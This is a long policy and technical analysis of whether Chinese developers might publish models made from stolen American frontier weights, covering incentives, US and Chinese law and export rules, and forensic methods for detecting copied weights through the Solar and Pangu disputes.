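Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best recent example of a company publishing a model near the frontier. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters. It is within one generation of American frontier models by independent measures, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026).

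Publishing the weights doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot's business. K3's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Sharma notes that revenue from Moonshot's paid service has reportedly tripled since the release.

In the week before Moonshot uploaded the weights, the White House science adviser accused it of distilling American models and the Treasury Secretary raised the prospect of sanctions. Moonshot published anyway. It had already promised the weights, and withholding them might have looked like a confession. Shepard and Eastland report that on the day of the upload, Beijing warned it would retaliate against any American penalties on Chinese AI companies, so Moonshot could expect some protection. Still, the episode suggests that an accusation of distillation does not stop a company from publishing, though an accusation of handling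 stolen weights would be much more serious.

Chinese developers have several reasons to publish their models, one of which is to get more people to use them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derive from Alibaba's Qwen family. Some of the people who build on Qwen then become customers of Alibaba's cloud business.

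Trust matters especially to companies that want American customers. Cheung and Wang quote an interview in which Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said his company has to be open to enter the American market, since otherwise "people just don't accept your API". An API lets a customer's software send questions to a model on the developer's machines. With open weights, customers can run the model themselves and send nothing to China.

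Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that publishing also brings attention, which helps start-ups recruit researchers and raise money. He adds that Chinese companies have too few chips to serve all their users while training their next models. If they publish the weights, other companies can serve some of those users. Domestic chipmakers can also adapt their products to a published model. When DeepSeek released its latest model in spring 2026, eight domestic chipmakers had it running on the first day, according to Sharma.

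The Chinese government encourages openness. Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference in July that countries should encourage open source and sharing, and Beijing hopes that developing countries that adopt Chinese models will also adopt Chinese technical standards. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) cautions that this support may not last and that it is unclear whether companies can make enough money from open models. Some companies also keep models closed, as ByteDance does with Doubao.

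### Which of these reasons survive a theft

Of the benefits a company gets from publishing a model, adoption would be reduced least if the model were stolen. Developers choose a model for its abilities, price and licence, and they wouldn't know this one was stolen. If the theft became public later, large business customers would probably leave, but many people would keep using the copies they had.

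Publishing a stolen model has a mixed effect on trust. Cautious foreign customers want a model they can run on their own computers, and a stolen model runs there as well as any other. But publication also lets strangers examine the file, which a company with a stolen model has good reason to fear.

Passing off a stolen model as its own would hurt a company's recruitment and fundraising most. A developer attracts researchers by showing that its team can invent things, usually in a technical report on how it trained the model. A company that hadn't trained the model would have to make up the data, the costs and the failed experiments, and convince readers who train such models for a living. It could instead publish very little. That wouldn't look strange in itself, since Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without a technical report, but it wouldn't impress anyone. New recruits might soon notice that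 the company has no record of work that could have produced its best model. Investors are paying for the ability to make the next model, which the stolen weights don't provide.

The shortage of chips is still a reason to publish, since other companies would run the model on their own chips. Whether official encouragement is also a reason would depend on which officials the company listened to. The ministries that promote open models might not know about the theft, while the intelligence service that supplied the weights could forbid publication. The company would have more reason to obey the service, which knows that the company has stolen weights.

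The company should also compare the stolen model with what it could publish honestly. Moonshot already gets downloads, attention and customers from K3. Publishing a stolen model would add only the benefit of having a model somewhat better than K3, and Moonshot would take on the whole risk of exposure.

A company would still have little reason to publish the stolen model once it is older. If Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, the company's own models would be about as good after that time, so it would gain almost nothing by publishing the stolen one. The file would also be just as incriminating as on the first day. A state, however, might see an old model as safe to release.

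### What American law could do to the company

The US Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime for a company to receive or possess a trade secret that it knows was stolen, as well as to steal one. If the company also intends or knows that its conduct will benefit a foreign government, the maximum fine is $10 million or three times the secret's value to the company, whichever is greater. That value includes the development costs the company avoided, so a stolen model that saved the company $300 million in development costs could lead to a fine of $900 million.

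The victim could also sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which applies if the company had reason to know that the secret was stolen. A company that the state had deceived might have a good defence at first, but it could no longer plead ignorance once the victim sent it convincing evidence, and it might become liable if it kept selling the model. It's unclear whether training on a stolen model's answers counts as using the stolen weights, and no court seems to have decided this.

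Both laws apply to a foreign company's conduct abroad only if an act that furthered the offence took place in the United States. This condition may be easy to meet. Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, hired engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia who brought Motorola's source code with them. In 2020 a Chicago jury awarded Motorola about $765 million, which the courts later reduced. An appeals court held in 2024 that the civil law covered Hytera's sales around the world because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. By the same reasoning, uploading a stolen model to an American hosting site might be enough.

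Collecting on a judgment is harder than winning one, especially against Moonshot and DeepSeek, which have much less property that an American court could seize than Alibaba does. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, and it sells access to Qwen4-Max from Virginia.

The Commerce Department can act faster than a court. Its Entity List names foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. In October 2018 the department added Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory-chip maker that the American company Micron had accused of using stolen Micron designs. Jinhua relied on American equipment, so its production soon stalled. A judge acquitted Jinhua of the criminal charges in 2024, more than five years after the listing.

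An AI developer can apparently cope more easily with being on the Entity List. Z.ai has been on it since January 2025, according to Luong, yet it has since raised billions of dollars in a share sale and offers its models through Amazon's cloud service. The list limits what Americans may export to Z.ai but doesn't stop them buying from it, and export controls already kept the best American chips out of China.

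The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, is a greater threat. It requires the president to report to Congress on foreign people and companies that have knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets, where the theft seriously threatens national security or the economy. Unless he waives the penalties, he must impose at least five of those listed in the Act on each company he names, such as freezing its American assets, cutting it off from American banks or banning Americans from investing in it. Its chief executive and directors may face sanctions too. The Act treats a company as acting knowingly if it should have known about the theft, so a disguised dataset might not protect a company that had ignored obvious warning signs.

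### Whether Washington carried out its threats

American officials had threatened sanctions over distillation but had not imposed them by the autumn. On 3 September Sharma said the administration was still considering them, along with Entity List designations and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. In mid-October a Bloomberg report, published by The Straits Times as *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), still referred to "potential US sanctions". The State Department did announce sanctions that month, but over the files that Linwei Ding took from Google. The November restrictions on rented computing power applied to Chinese clients generally, not just to the companies that American agencies had accused.

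The US government would be unlikely to spare a company that published a stolen frontier model, though a Chinese executive might conclude that it is slow to punish copying. After a jury convicted Ding of theft, the government sanctioned even an alleged early investor in his start-up.

A company might lose foreign business before it faced any official penalty. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, would have to decide whether to keep offering a model that an American rival of the model's developer had identified as stolen. Business customers tend to avoid products that a court might order them to stop using. Zhipu and MiniMax, whose shares trade in Hong Kong, would also have to explain the accusation to their shareholders.

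### What Beijing lets companies publish

A Chinese company also needs its own government to tolerate the release. Webster points out that Beijing can use legal or other means to stop companies from releasing weights. He infers from Beijing's inaction that officials did not consider the release of K3 and other recent models an unacceptable risk.

By the summer of 2026, China's Commerce Ministry had spent a month meeting companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, three people told Reuters (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 8 July 2026). The talks covered both closed and open-weight models. One source said that officials also considered making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law.

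Legal experts suggested a tiered system at a roundtable in May. Under it, companies could release basic open-source tools after a simple filing. More advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would remain unpublished or be available only in China.

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that China bans or restricts from export. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that met any one of these conditions:

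- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects at the time of export.

The ranking condition is very broad because it could cover safety, training efficiency or how often people use the model, and the draft names no ranking body (ChinaTalk, 2026). Bloomberg reported that the size and ranking conditions apply only to models trained on "important data", a legal category of sensitive information. But *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Akin, lists models trained on such data separately, so a model could need a licence on either ground.

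Of the two numerical conditions, only the one on size currently covers any Chinese models. By 20 October, four of them had at least 2 trillion parameters, including K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, while none that companies had released was thought to have taken 10²⁶ operations to train, according to ChinaTalk. The largest training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵. The two measures diverge because the amount of computing depends on the active parameters, and Qwen4-Max, for example, has 2.4 trillion parameters but only 71 billion active ones. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the amount that Luong gives for the earlier Qwen3-Max, the training took roughly:

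6 × 71 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations

This is less than a sixth of the limit, even though the model exceeds the limit on parameters.

A stolen American model would stand out here. Luong gives an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for training Grok 4, which the American developer xAI released in 2025. If a Chinese company honestly classified a stolen model of that kind, it would report 25 times as much computing as any known Chinese training run. The company would have to misstate the figure, or somebody in the ministry would have to know about the theft.

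### Easier treatment for open releases

The draft restricts open-weight releases much less than the conditions suggest. In a statement reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Commerce Ministry promised automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, so that companies could export almost as soon as they reported it. Technology that is already public would need no licence. ChinaTalk notes that this exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect.

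Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreign customers use it through a website, an app or an API would not. A company with a stolen model therefore has another reason to offer it as a service, since it could sell to foreigners without applying for an export licence.

The automatic licences apply only to restricted technologies, however, and some others would be banned outright. According to Akin, the ban would cover AI technology for generating malicious code that meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It isn't clear whether a general-purpose model would ever fall under the ban, but if one did, it would most likely have exceptional hacking abilities.

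While the ministry considers the final rules, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, gives licensing model weights to foreign users as an example of what they must register. The firm also warns that the promised automatic licences are not yet in force. It is less clear whether simply posting weights online requires registration, but ChinaTalk thinks a question on the form about exports without a contract may refer to this.

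Companies seem to be registering open releases. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that one of the state broadcaster's social media accounts announced on 22 October, six days after the requirement began, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing. But neither company appears among the developers of the four models above 2 trillion parameters, so their registrations don't show how officials would treat an open release of that size.

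Registering a stolen model would also make the theft harder to keep secret. The company would leave a record in a ministry separate from the service that stole the model. Officials there would either have to learn about the theft or process the release without knowing the model was stolen.

### What changed in November

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and the ministry does not appear to have issued a final catalogue in the weeks that followed. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer on 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal, though the firm may have written it earlier. The ministry did announce export controls on legged robots on 30 November, according to Moroses's *China Adds Legged Robots To Export Control List* (2026).

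Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max the day after comments closed and kept its weights private. Cheung and Wang note that Alibaba had also kept Qwen 3 Max closed, so this was less of a break with earlier Qwen flagships than Stan (2026) suggests in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Cheung and Wang also cite Chinese reports of a disagreement inside the company in January 2026, when technical staff wanted to release the weights in full and managers cared more about revenue from the paid service. Alibaba has promised smaller open-weight Qwen4 models but has not given their sizes or a release date.

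Developers have also begun to limit what their models can do. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The reporters link these changes to the draft export ban. Companies had other reasons for caution, since security researchers had recently found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. Z.ai carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights in August, two months before the draft appeared.

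A company would find it harder to remove hacking abilities from a stolen model than from one it trained itself, because it couldn't filter the original training data. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, recommended that method to Ding and Anderson. A student model would be easier to make safe, since the company could leave hacking out of the examples used to train it.

### Whether Beijing is closing its models

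Observers disagree about what these events mean. One interpretation is that Beijing is beginning to stop Chinese companies from publishing their best models. It discussed limits with companies in July and drafted controls in October. On this view, it got what it wanted in November, when the country's most prominent publisher of open models kept its flagship model private. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees strong cyber capabilities as strategic assets that need tighter export controls.

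On the other reading, Beijing is acquiring the power to close its models but not yet using it. Thorbecke takes this view in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*. This reading explains why the ministry offered automatic licences for open releases, which would be odd in a plan to stop them. It also fits the quick registration of DeepSeek and MiniMax.

The second reading fits the evidence better for now. Alibaba's decision only weakly supports the first, because the draft did not require the company to keep Qwen4-Max private, and Alibaba had a commercial reason to do so and had been arguing about it since January. A better test would come if a company asked to publish a new model with more than 2 trillion parameters after the final rules took effect. Beijing would have given up little if the licence really were automatic, but if officials delayed or refused it, the promise of easier treatment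 would prove much less useful than companies had hoped.

Webster wrote in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. He thought a cyber threat to Chinese interests might lead it to favour control, but doubted that fear of dissidents would, because the authorities already watch the domestic internet closely.

The two readings have similar short-run consequences for stolen weights. Under both, a company would have to tell officials about its most powerful models before releasing them abroad, which would give an intelligence service an easy opportunity to stop a release if it wanted to. A company that published anyway could not claim to have misunderstood the government's wishes.

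### Three products a company could release

The company's incentives depend heavily on what it makes from the stolen material. The table compares three products. The last column is a judgement, since no company is known to have faced the choice.

| Product | Must the company know of the theft? | What outsiders can examine | Position under the draft export rules | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
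| The stolen model, trained further, with open weights | Yes | Its weights and behaviour | Needs a licence if above any limit | Low |
| A smaller model trained on its outputs, with open weights | No | The smaller model's weights and behaviour | No licence if below the limits | Fairly high |
| A service that runs the stolen model | Yes | Its behaviour only | Foreign access is not an export | Moderate, higher inside China |

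Publishing the full derived model makes sense only in unusual circumstances. The company might expect sanctions whatever it did, or the victim might already have announced the theft and named the company. A government might also order the release to hurt American developers, largely regardless of what the company wanted. Otherwise the company would be giving its accusers the best evidence they could get, for benefits it could mostly get by publishing its own work.

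Sberbank, which is already under American sanctions, might be more willing than Alibaba to publish a version of the model. In November 2025 it published the weights of a language model with about 700 billion parameters. But a Russian model that suddenly matched the best American models would immediately attract suspicion.

A smaller model trained on the stolen model's outputs is much easier to publish than the stolen model itself. Alibaba's plan to keep its flagship private and release smaller versions suggests that smaller models will continue to appear even if the largest ones don't. The company can keep the smaller model under 2 trillion parameters, whereas the stolen model's size is fixed. It can also describe the training truthfully, apart from where some of the data came from. If the state has deceived the company about the data, nobody there has any special reason to hesitate.

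An invented example shows how much this matters to the last factor in the chain, the probability of publication given hand-over. Suppose that a quarter of hand-overs involve the full weights, and that companies publish a model made directly from them 5 percent of the time. Suppose the other three quarters involve only training data, and that companies publish a model trained on it 60 percent of the time. Then:

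P(publication given hand-over) = 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.60 ≈ 0.46

About 97 percent of the published models would be students. The example leaves out companies that receive the full weights and publish only a student, and including them would raise the share. So even if publication after a hand-over is fairly likely, the public would be unlikely to get the stolen model itself.

A service releases no weights, but it could lead to an open-weight model. Other Chinese developers could query it and train on the answers, as American agencies say they already do with American services. These developers would have no more reason than any other customer to know that the model was stolen, and some of them routinely publish their weights. The company that received the stolen model could log their questions and ban them, but it would have the same trouble keeping them out as Anthropic has had. It could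 hardly complain in public, because investigators looking into its rivals might also ask about its own model.

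## Recognising a copied model from its weights

If a company publishes a model that it made by further training stolen weights, the victim can compare the published weights with its own. Tests that do this work well when a model's makers did nothing to hide its origin. Researchers know much less about how the tests would perform against a skilled team trying to hide a theft.

### Why further training leaves the inherited structure in place

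Training starts from random weights. Countless different sets of weights would make an equally useful model, and the random start largely determines which one a training run produces.

The order of a model's units can be evidence that it was copied. A language model consists of layers, each containing thousands of units that combine the numbers they receive and pass on a result. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the model's answers exactly the same. The number of possible orders for a layer of 10,000 units has more than 35,000 digits. Two teams working separately would practically never arrive at the same order, but a copy starts with the order of the original.

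Later training is unlikely to change this order much. As Zhang and Goldstein (2025) explain in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, training moves the weights in whatever direction reduces the model's errors. Rearranging or rotating the model's internal coordinates doesn't change its errors, so training doesn't move the weights in those directions. In an idealised case, this inherited arrangement would never change. Most developers' training methods don't quite meet the conditions for this, but Zhang and Goldstein still found very strong matches in models that had been trained on trillions more tokens.

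In *HuRef*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) treat all of a model's weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each weight. They found that once the initial training has settled, the arrow's direction hardly changes, whether developers continue that training or fine-tune the model to follow instructions.

### What the victim can check

Outsiders can't run these tests on a stolen closed model, because they don't have the original. The victim can compare its original weights with any open-weight model it downloads. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) notes that most lineage tests check a suspect model against one designated source, which is enough for the victim.

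*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a program that makes the comparison by reading samples from fixed positions in a published file. For a model with 7 billion weights, it downloads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes and finishes in around two minutes on a laptop. Hugging Face hosts nearly three million models, over 60 percent of which have no documented parent. A frontier developer could check only the few dozen a year that are good enough to have come from its own work.

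American developers have repeatedly accused Chinese companies of distillation, but none seems to have accused one of publishing a model made from stolen weights. Since developers could easily test published weights for copying, their silence is modest evidence that no leading Chinese open-weight model is a direct copy of one of theirs. The evidence would be stronger if any developer had said that it had checked. A developer might also have found a match and told only its government.

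### Direct similarity

The simplest test lists all the weights of each model in the same order and measures whether the two lists point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights at position i in the two models. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated random directions score 0 on average. With long lists, chance rarely moves the score far from 0. Its standard deviation in n dimensions is 1/√n, so for 10 million weights it is:

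1 ÷ √10,000,000 ≈ 0.0003

If unrelated models behave like random directions, even a score of 0.05 would be about 158 standard deviations from zero, so chance would essentially never produce it. A copy could therefore lose most of its resemblance to the original and still be easy to recognise.

Bin Adil and Aamir compared Mistral-7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, with a compressed copy of it. The copy's similarity score was 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

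The test also needs the two lists to line up. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared Meta's Llama 2 with several models that other developers had made from it. Two lightly trained versions scored above 0.99, but a version trained on 1.8 billion more tokens scored only 0.025. Misaligned lists are a more likely cause of the low score than the extra training, because another comparison of the same two models' weights gave 0.9994. Lists can become misaligned when a developer adds a few tokens to the vocabulary, which shifts every later weight.

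Such a slip can make a model look unrelated to the one it was derived from. Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2 through 700 billion tokens of training, scored 0.0098, lower than the 0.0194 for a pair of models in the same study that had inherited no weights from each other.

### When unrelated models look alike: the Solar dispute

Cosine similarity can also make unrelated models look related, because some weights are much the same in every model. The main example is the weights of layer normalisation (LayerNorm), a step that keeps the numbers passing through a layer at a manageable size. These weights usually start at 1 and stay largely positive, so the lists of them from two models point in roughly the same direction even if the models were trained separately.

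Suppose that in two unrelated models these weights vary independently around an average of m, with a standard deviation of s. The cosine similarity will be about:

m² ÷ (m² + s²)

If m is 1 and s is 0.2, the cosine similarity is 0.96. A layer in the models discussed below has 4,096 such weights, so the cosine similarity between random directions would have a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. Someone who assumed random directions would conclude that 0.96 was about 60 standard deviations from zero and that one model must be a copy. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them avoids this error. It turns the cosine similarity into the Pearson correlation, which measures whether the two lists rise and fall together.

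On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the South Korean start-up Sionic AI, publicly claimed that Upstage, another Korean company, had derived its model Solar Open 100B from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. His main evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8 percent between the two models' LayerNorm weights, KoreaTechDesk reported. The accusation was dangerous for Upstage because it was one of five teams in a government programme to develop independent Korean models and faced a first round of elimination that month.

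Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, responded at a verification meeting in Seoul. The company also had to explain the software it had published for running the model. According to Digital Today, it said it had used parts of an open-source codebase to make the model easier to run, as the licence allowed, and had corrected the credit.

Sionic AI then redid its analysis with the averages removed and added other pairs of models for comparison. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* gives these results:

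| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3, which its developer made from GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and Microsoft's unrelated Phi | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By the original measure, Solar and GLM each resembled Phi more than they resembled each other. Layers at different depths of Solar and GLM had an average cosine similarity of 0.94, almost as high as the 0.95 for layers at the same depth. If one model were a real copy of the other, layers at the same depth would be clearly more similar than the rest.

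Sionic AI withdrew its technical conclusion. The new figures leave no support for the accusation, but they don't prove that Upstage trained Solar independently, since LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002 percent of the model. Upstage kept building on the disputed model, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's successor as a scaled-up version.

### Comparisons that survive reordering

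A position-by-position comparison fails if someone has reordered the units. When Zhang and colleagues reordered the units of Llama 2, its direct similarity to the unaltered model fell from 1 to 0, although it still worked the same for users.

Zeng and colleagues compared products of weights, which stay the same when a model's units are reordered. If one unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 5, and another has 3 and 7, the products add up to 31 whichever unit comes first. Multiplying whole tables of weights together in this way also gives numbers that don't depend on the order. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, such a measure stayed above 0.98 for two reordered models but fell to 0.19 for Llama 2, so the approach does not always work.

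Another approach is to match the two models' units before comparing the models. A standard algorithm pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) combined this matching with a measure of overall similarity. It correctly classified all 60 related and all 90 unrelated pairs of models, and the calculation took less than 30 seconds on a gaming graphics card.

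### Comparing what happens inside the models

REEF, the method that Zhang and colleagues developed, compares models while they run. It has four steps:

1. Give both models the same few hundred pieces of text.
2. Record the activations, meaning the numbers that the units in a chosen layer produce for each text.
3. For each model, work out how similar its activations are for every possible pair of texts. With 200 texts this gives a table of 200 rows and 200 columns.
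4. Measure how closely the two tables agree.

The measure in the last step is centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) ÷ √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

X and Y are the two sets of activations, and HSIC measures how much their tables vary together. The score runs from 0 to 1. Reordering a model's units doesn't change its table. The two models can have different numbers of units because both tables have one row per text.

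In one middle layer, the average score between Llama 2 and models derived from it was 0.997, compared with 0.22 for unrelated models. The next table compares REEF with direct similarity after different kinds of change, including pruning (removing parts of a model to make it smaller) and merging (averaging the weights of several models).

| What developers or testers did to the model | Direct similarity | REEF |
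|---|---|---|
| Trained it on 370 million more tokens | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Trained it on 700 billion more tokens | 0.010 | 0.996 |
| Pruned it from 7 to 1.3 billion weights and retrained it | 0.000 | 0.968 |
| Merged three models into one | 0.999 | 0.937 to 0.964 |
| Reordered its units | 0.000 | 1.000 |

Some other results in the study need caution. Zhang and colleagues report high scores between a small chat model and three larger models it had learned from, but these match the scores for three pruned models to four decimal places. One set is probably a copying error.

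A high REEF score is also weaker evidence of stolen weights than a match between the weights. Another model in the study started from Llama 2 and was trained to imitate the predictions of two others, OpenLLaMA and MPT. It scored 0.67 against OpenLLaMA and 0.62 against MPT, far above the usual score for unrelated models, although it had inherited no weights from either. A model trained only on a closed model's answers might therefore get a suspicious score even if its developer never had the closed model's weights.

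### Tests that yield a p-value

Most lineage tests don't provide a p-value, which is the probability that two unrelated models would look at least as similar by chance as the pair being tested. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they rely instead on thresholds that seemed to work on past examples, with no statistical guarantee.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, obtained exact p-values from the arbitrary order of the units. Their basic test works as follows:

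1. Measure the similarity between the original model and the suspect.
2. Make 99 copies of the original, each with its units in a new random order. These copies behave exactly like the original, and training would have been just as likely to produce any of them.
3. Measure the similarity between each copy and the suspect.
4. Rank the original among the copies. If the suspect is unrelated, the original has only a 1 in 100 chance of coming first, so coming first gives a p-value of 0.01.

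Reaching much smaller p-values this way would take an enormous number of copies. A faster version pairs each unit of the original model with the most similar unit of the suspect model, then checks whether the pairs follow the original order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2 and so on. It does this for each layer and combines the results.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. By their count, Llemma's extra training amounted to 37.5 percent of Llama 2's original training, but testing it against Llama 2 still gave a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. The tests thus clearly detected the inheritance in the same weights that had scored 0.0098 in the direct comparison.

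The guarantee requires assumptions about how the developer trained the original model, but none about the suspect model. The victim knows how it trained its own model, so it can check these assumptions without trusting the other company. They usually hold, though some training techniques break them.

If the suspect's developer has reordered the units, these tests will miss the connection. Zhu and colleagues designed another test that matches the two models' units twice, each time using a different set of the weights that feed into them. If the models are related, the two matchings agree, whatever order the units are in. This test isn't guaranteed to give exact p-values, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed as real p-values would be.

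The researchers also checked whether similar training could cause a false alarm. They trained two models with the same architecture, data and method, but from different random starts. After 18 billion tokens, the tests still classified them as unrelated. This matters because leading developers use many of the same methods and much of the same public text, so an accused company would probably blame any resemblance on that overlap.

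One of the test cases was a real leak. In January 2024 somebody posted a model called Miqu online, and the head of Mistral acknowledged that it was an early model his company had retrained from Llama 2. The test confirmed the connection to Llama 2, again with a p-value too small for the computer to represent.

Zhang and Goldstein's method compares the lists of numbers that models use to represent each token. It looks at tokens that both vocabularies share, finds the rotation that best lines up the two sets of lists, and tests whether that rotation is close to a simple reordering. The p-value is at most:

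p = d! × e^(−t²/2)

Here d is the length of each list, and t measures how well the lists match, with d being a perfect match. The factor d! is the number of possible orders, and it is included because the method looks for the best one. When d is 4,096, the formula gives values below 1 once t passes about 245, or 6 percent of a perfect match. At 10 percent, p is around 10⁻²³⁰⁰⁰.

A number like that shouldn't be taken literally, because it is valid only if the coordinates of unrelated models are random with respect to each other. Even a slight error in that assumption matters far more than chance does, as the Solar dispute showed. The number is convincing only if pairs of models known to be unrelated, tested the same way, give ordinary results.

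### How often the tests are wrong

Zhang and Goldstein compared several methods on LeaFBench, a collection of models with known relationships. One method, from *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), compares how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer. The last column shows how many related pairs each method finds when it wrongly flags 1 percent of unrelated pairs.

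| Method | Accuracy | Related pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| REEF | 89.2% | 63.4% |
| HuRef | 99.2% | 94.3% |
| Yoon and colleagues | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Zhang and Goldstein | 100% | 100% |

REEF does much worse in Zhang and Goldstein's tests than in its inventors' own. Zhang and Goldstein also had an interest in the result, since they were presenting a rival method.

Perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the collections are small. Bin Adil and Aamir had no false positives among 107 unrelated pairs, but a test with a true error rate of nearly 3 percent would achieve that about one time in twenty. Even a 1 percent error rate would be a problem for a developer that checked many models. If it tested 50 unrelated ones, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

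1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy. Their program reports a match only when it estimates the probability at 90 percent or more, and labels results between 50 and 90 percent suggestive but not conclusive. A developer could use a quick test of this kind to choose suspects, then run a stricter test on the full files.

Merging doesn't hide a model's parents from the program either. A merged model is roughly a weighted average of its parents, so the program can estimate each parent's share from samples of the weights. For one model whose maker had published the recipe, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares. Merging normally requires parents that already share an ancestor, so a company couldn't simply average a stolen model with its own unrelated one.

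### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Huawei's technical report, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), explains that the model is a mixture of experts, which has many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few of them for each token. A few days later a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which means turning an ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further.

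The claim came from the study by Yoon and colleagues. They calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four main tables in every layer's attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to one another. Plotting these values from the first layer to the last gave four curves per model, which they rescaled and compared. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Across twelve models, most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

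Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that it had developed Pangu itself and trained it from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips, The Decoder reported. The lab acknowledged using other open-source code but said it had followed the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The South China Morning Post's *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* reported that whistle-blowers had also raised doubts. The newspaper belongs to Alibaba, whose model Huawei had allegedly copied.

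There are good reasons to doubt that a correlation of 0.927 proves copying. Each curve has only one point per layer, or 48 in these models, and unrelated models tend to have similar curves. Twelve models form only 66 pairs, too few to show how often an unrelated pair would exceed 0.9. Within Alibaba's own Qwen family, correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and the top of that range is close to the Pangu result. Defenders of Pangu argued online that the same measure gave high scores for other pairs of models from different companies.

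The accusers were also hard to trust. The unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, according to Zhang (2025) on the technology site TMTPost. Three of the paper's references, supposedly from different months, have consecutive serial numbers, which suggests that somebody invented them. None of this changes the correlation, which depends only on the two published files.

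Other evidence supports the accusation. The method did very well when Zhang and Goldstein later tested it on LeaFBench. Yoon and colleagues also found very similar patterns in the two models' feed-forward weights, which make up most of a model outside the attention mechanism. They then examined a mixture of experts that Alibaba had openly upcycled from one of its own models, and found that its attention curves still resembled those of the original model.

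Huawei said it had trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, nearly 19 times the 700 billion tokens of further training that separate Llemma from Llama 2. If both that figure and the accusation are correct, the inherited pattern is extremely durable. Otherwise, either Huawei overstated how much training it had done or the resemblance has another cause.

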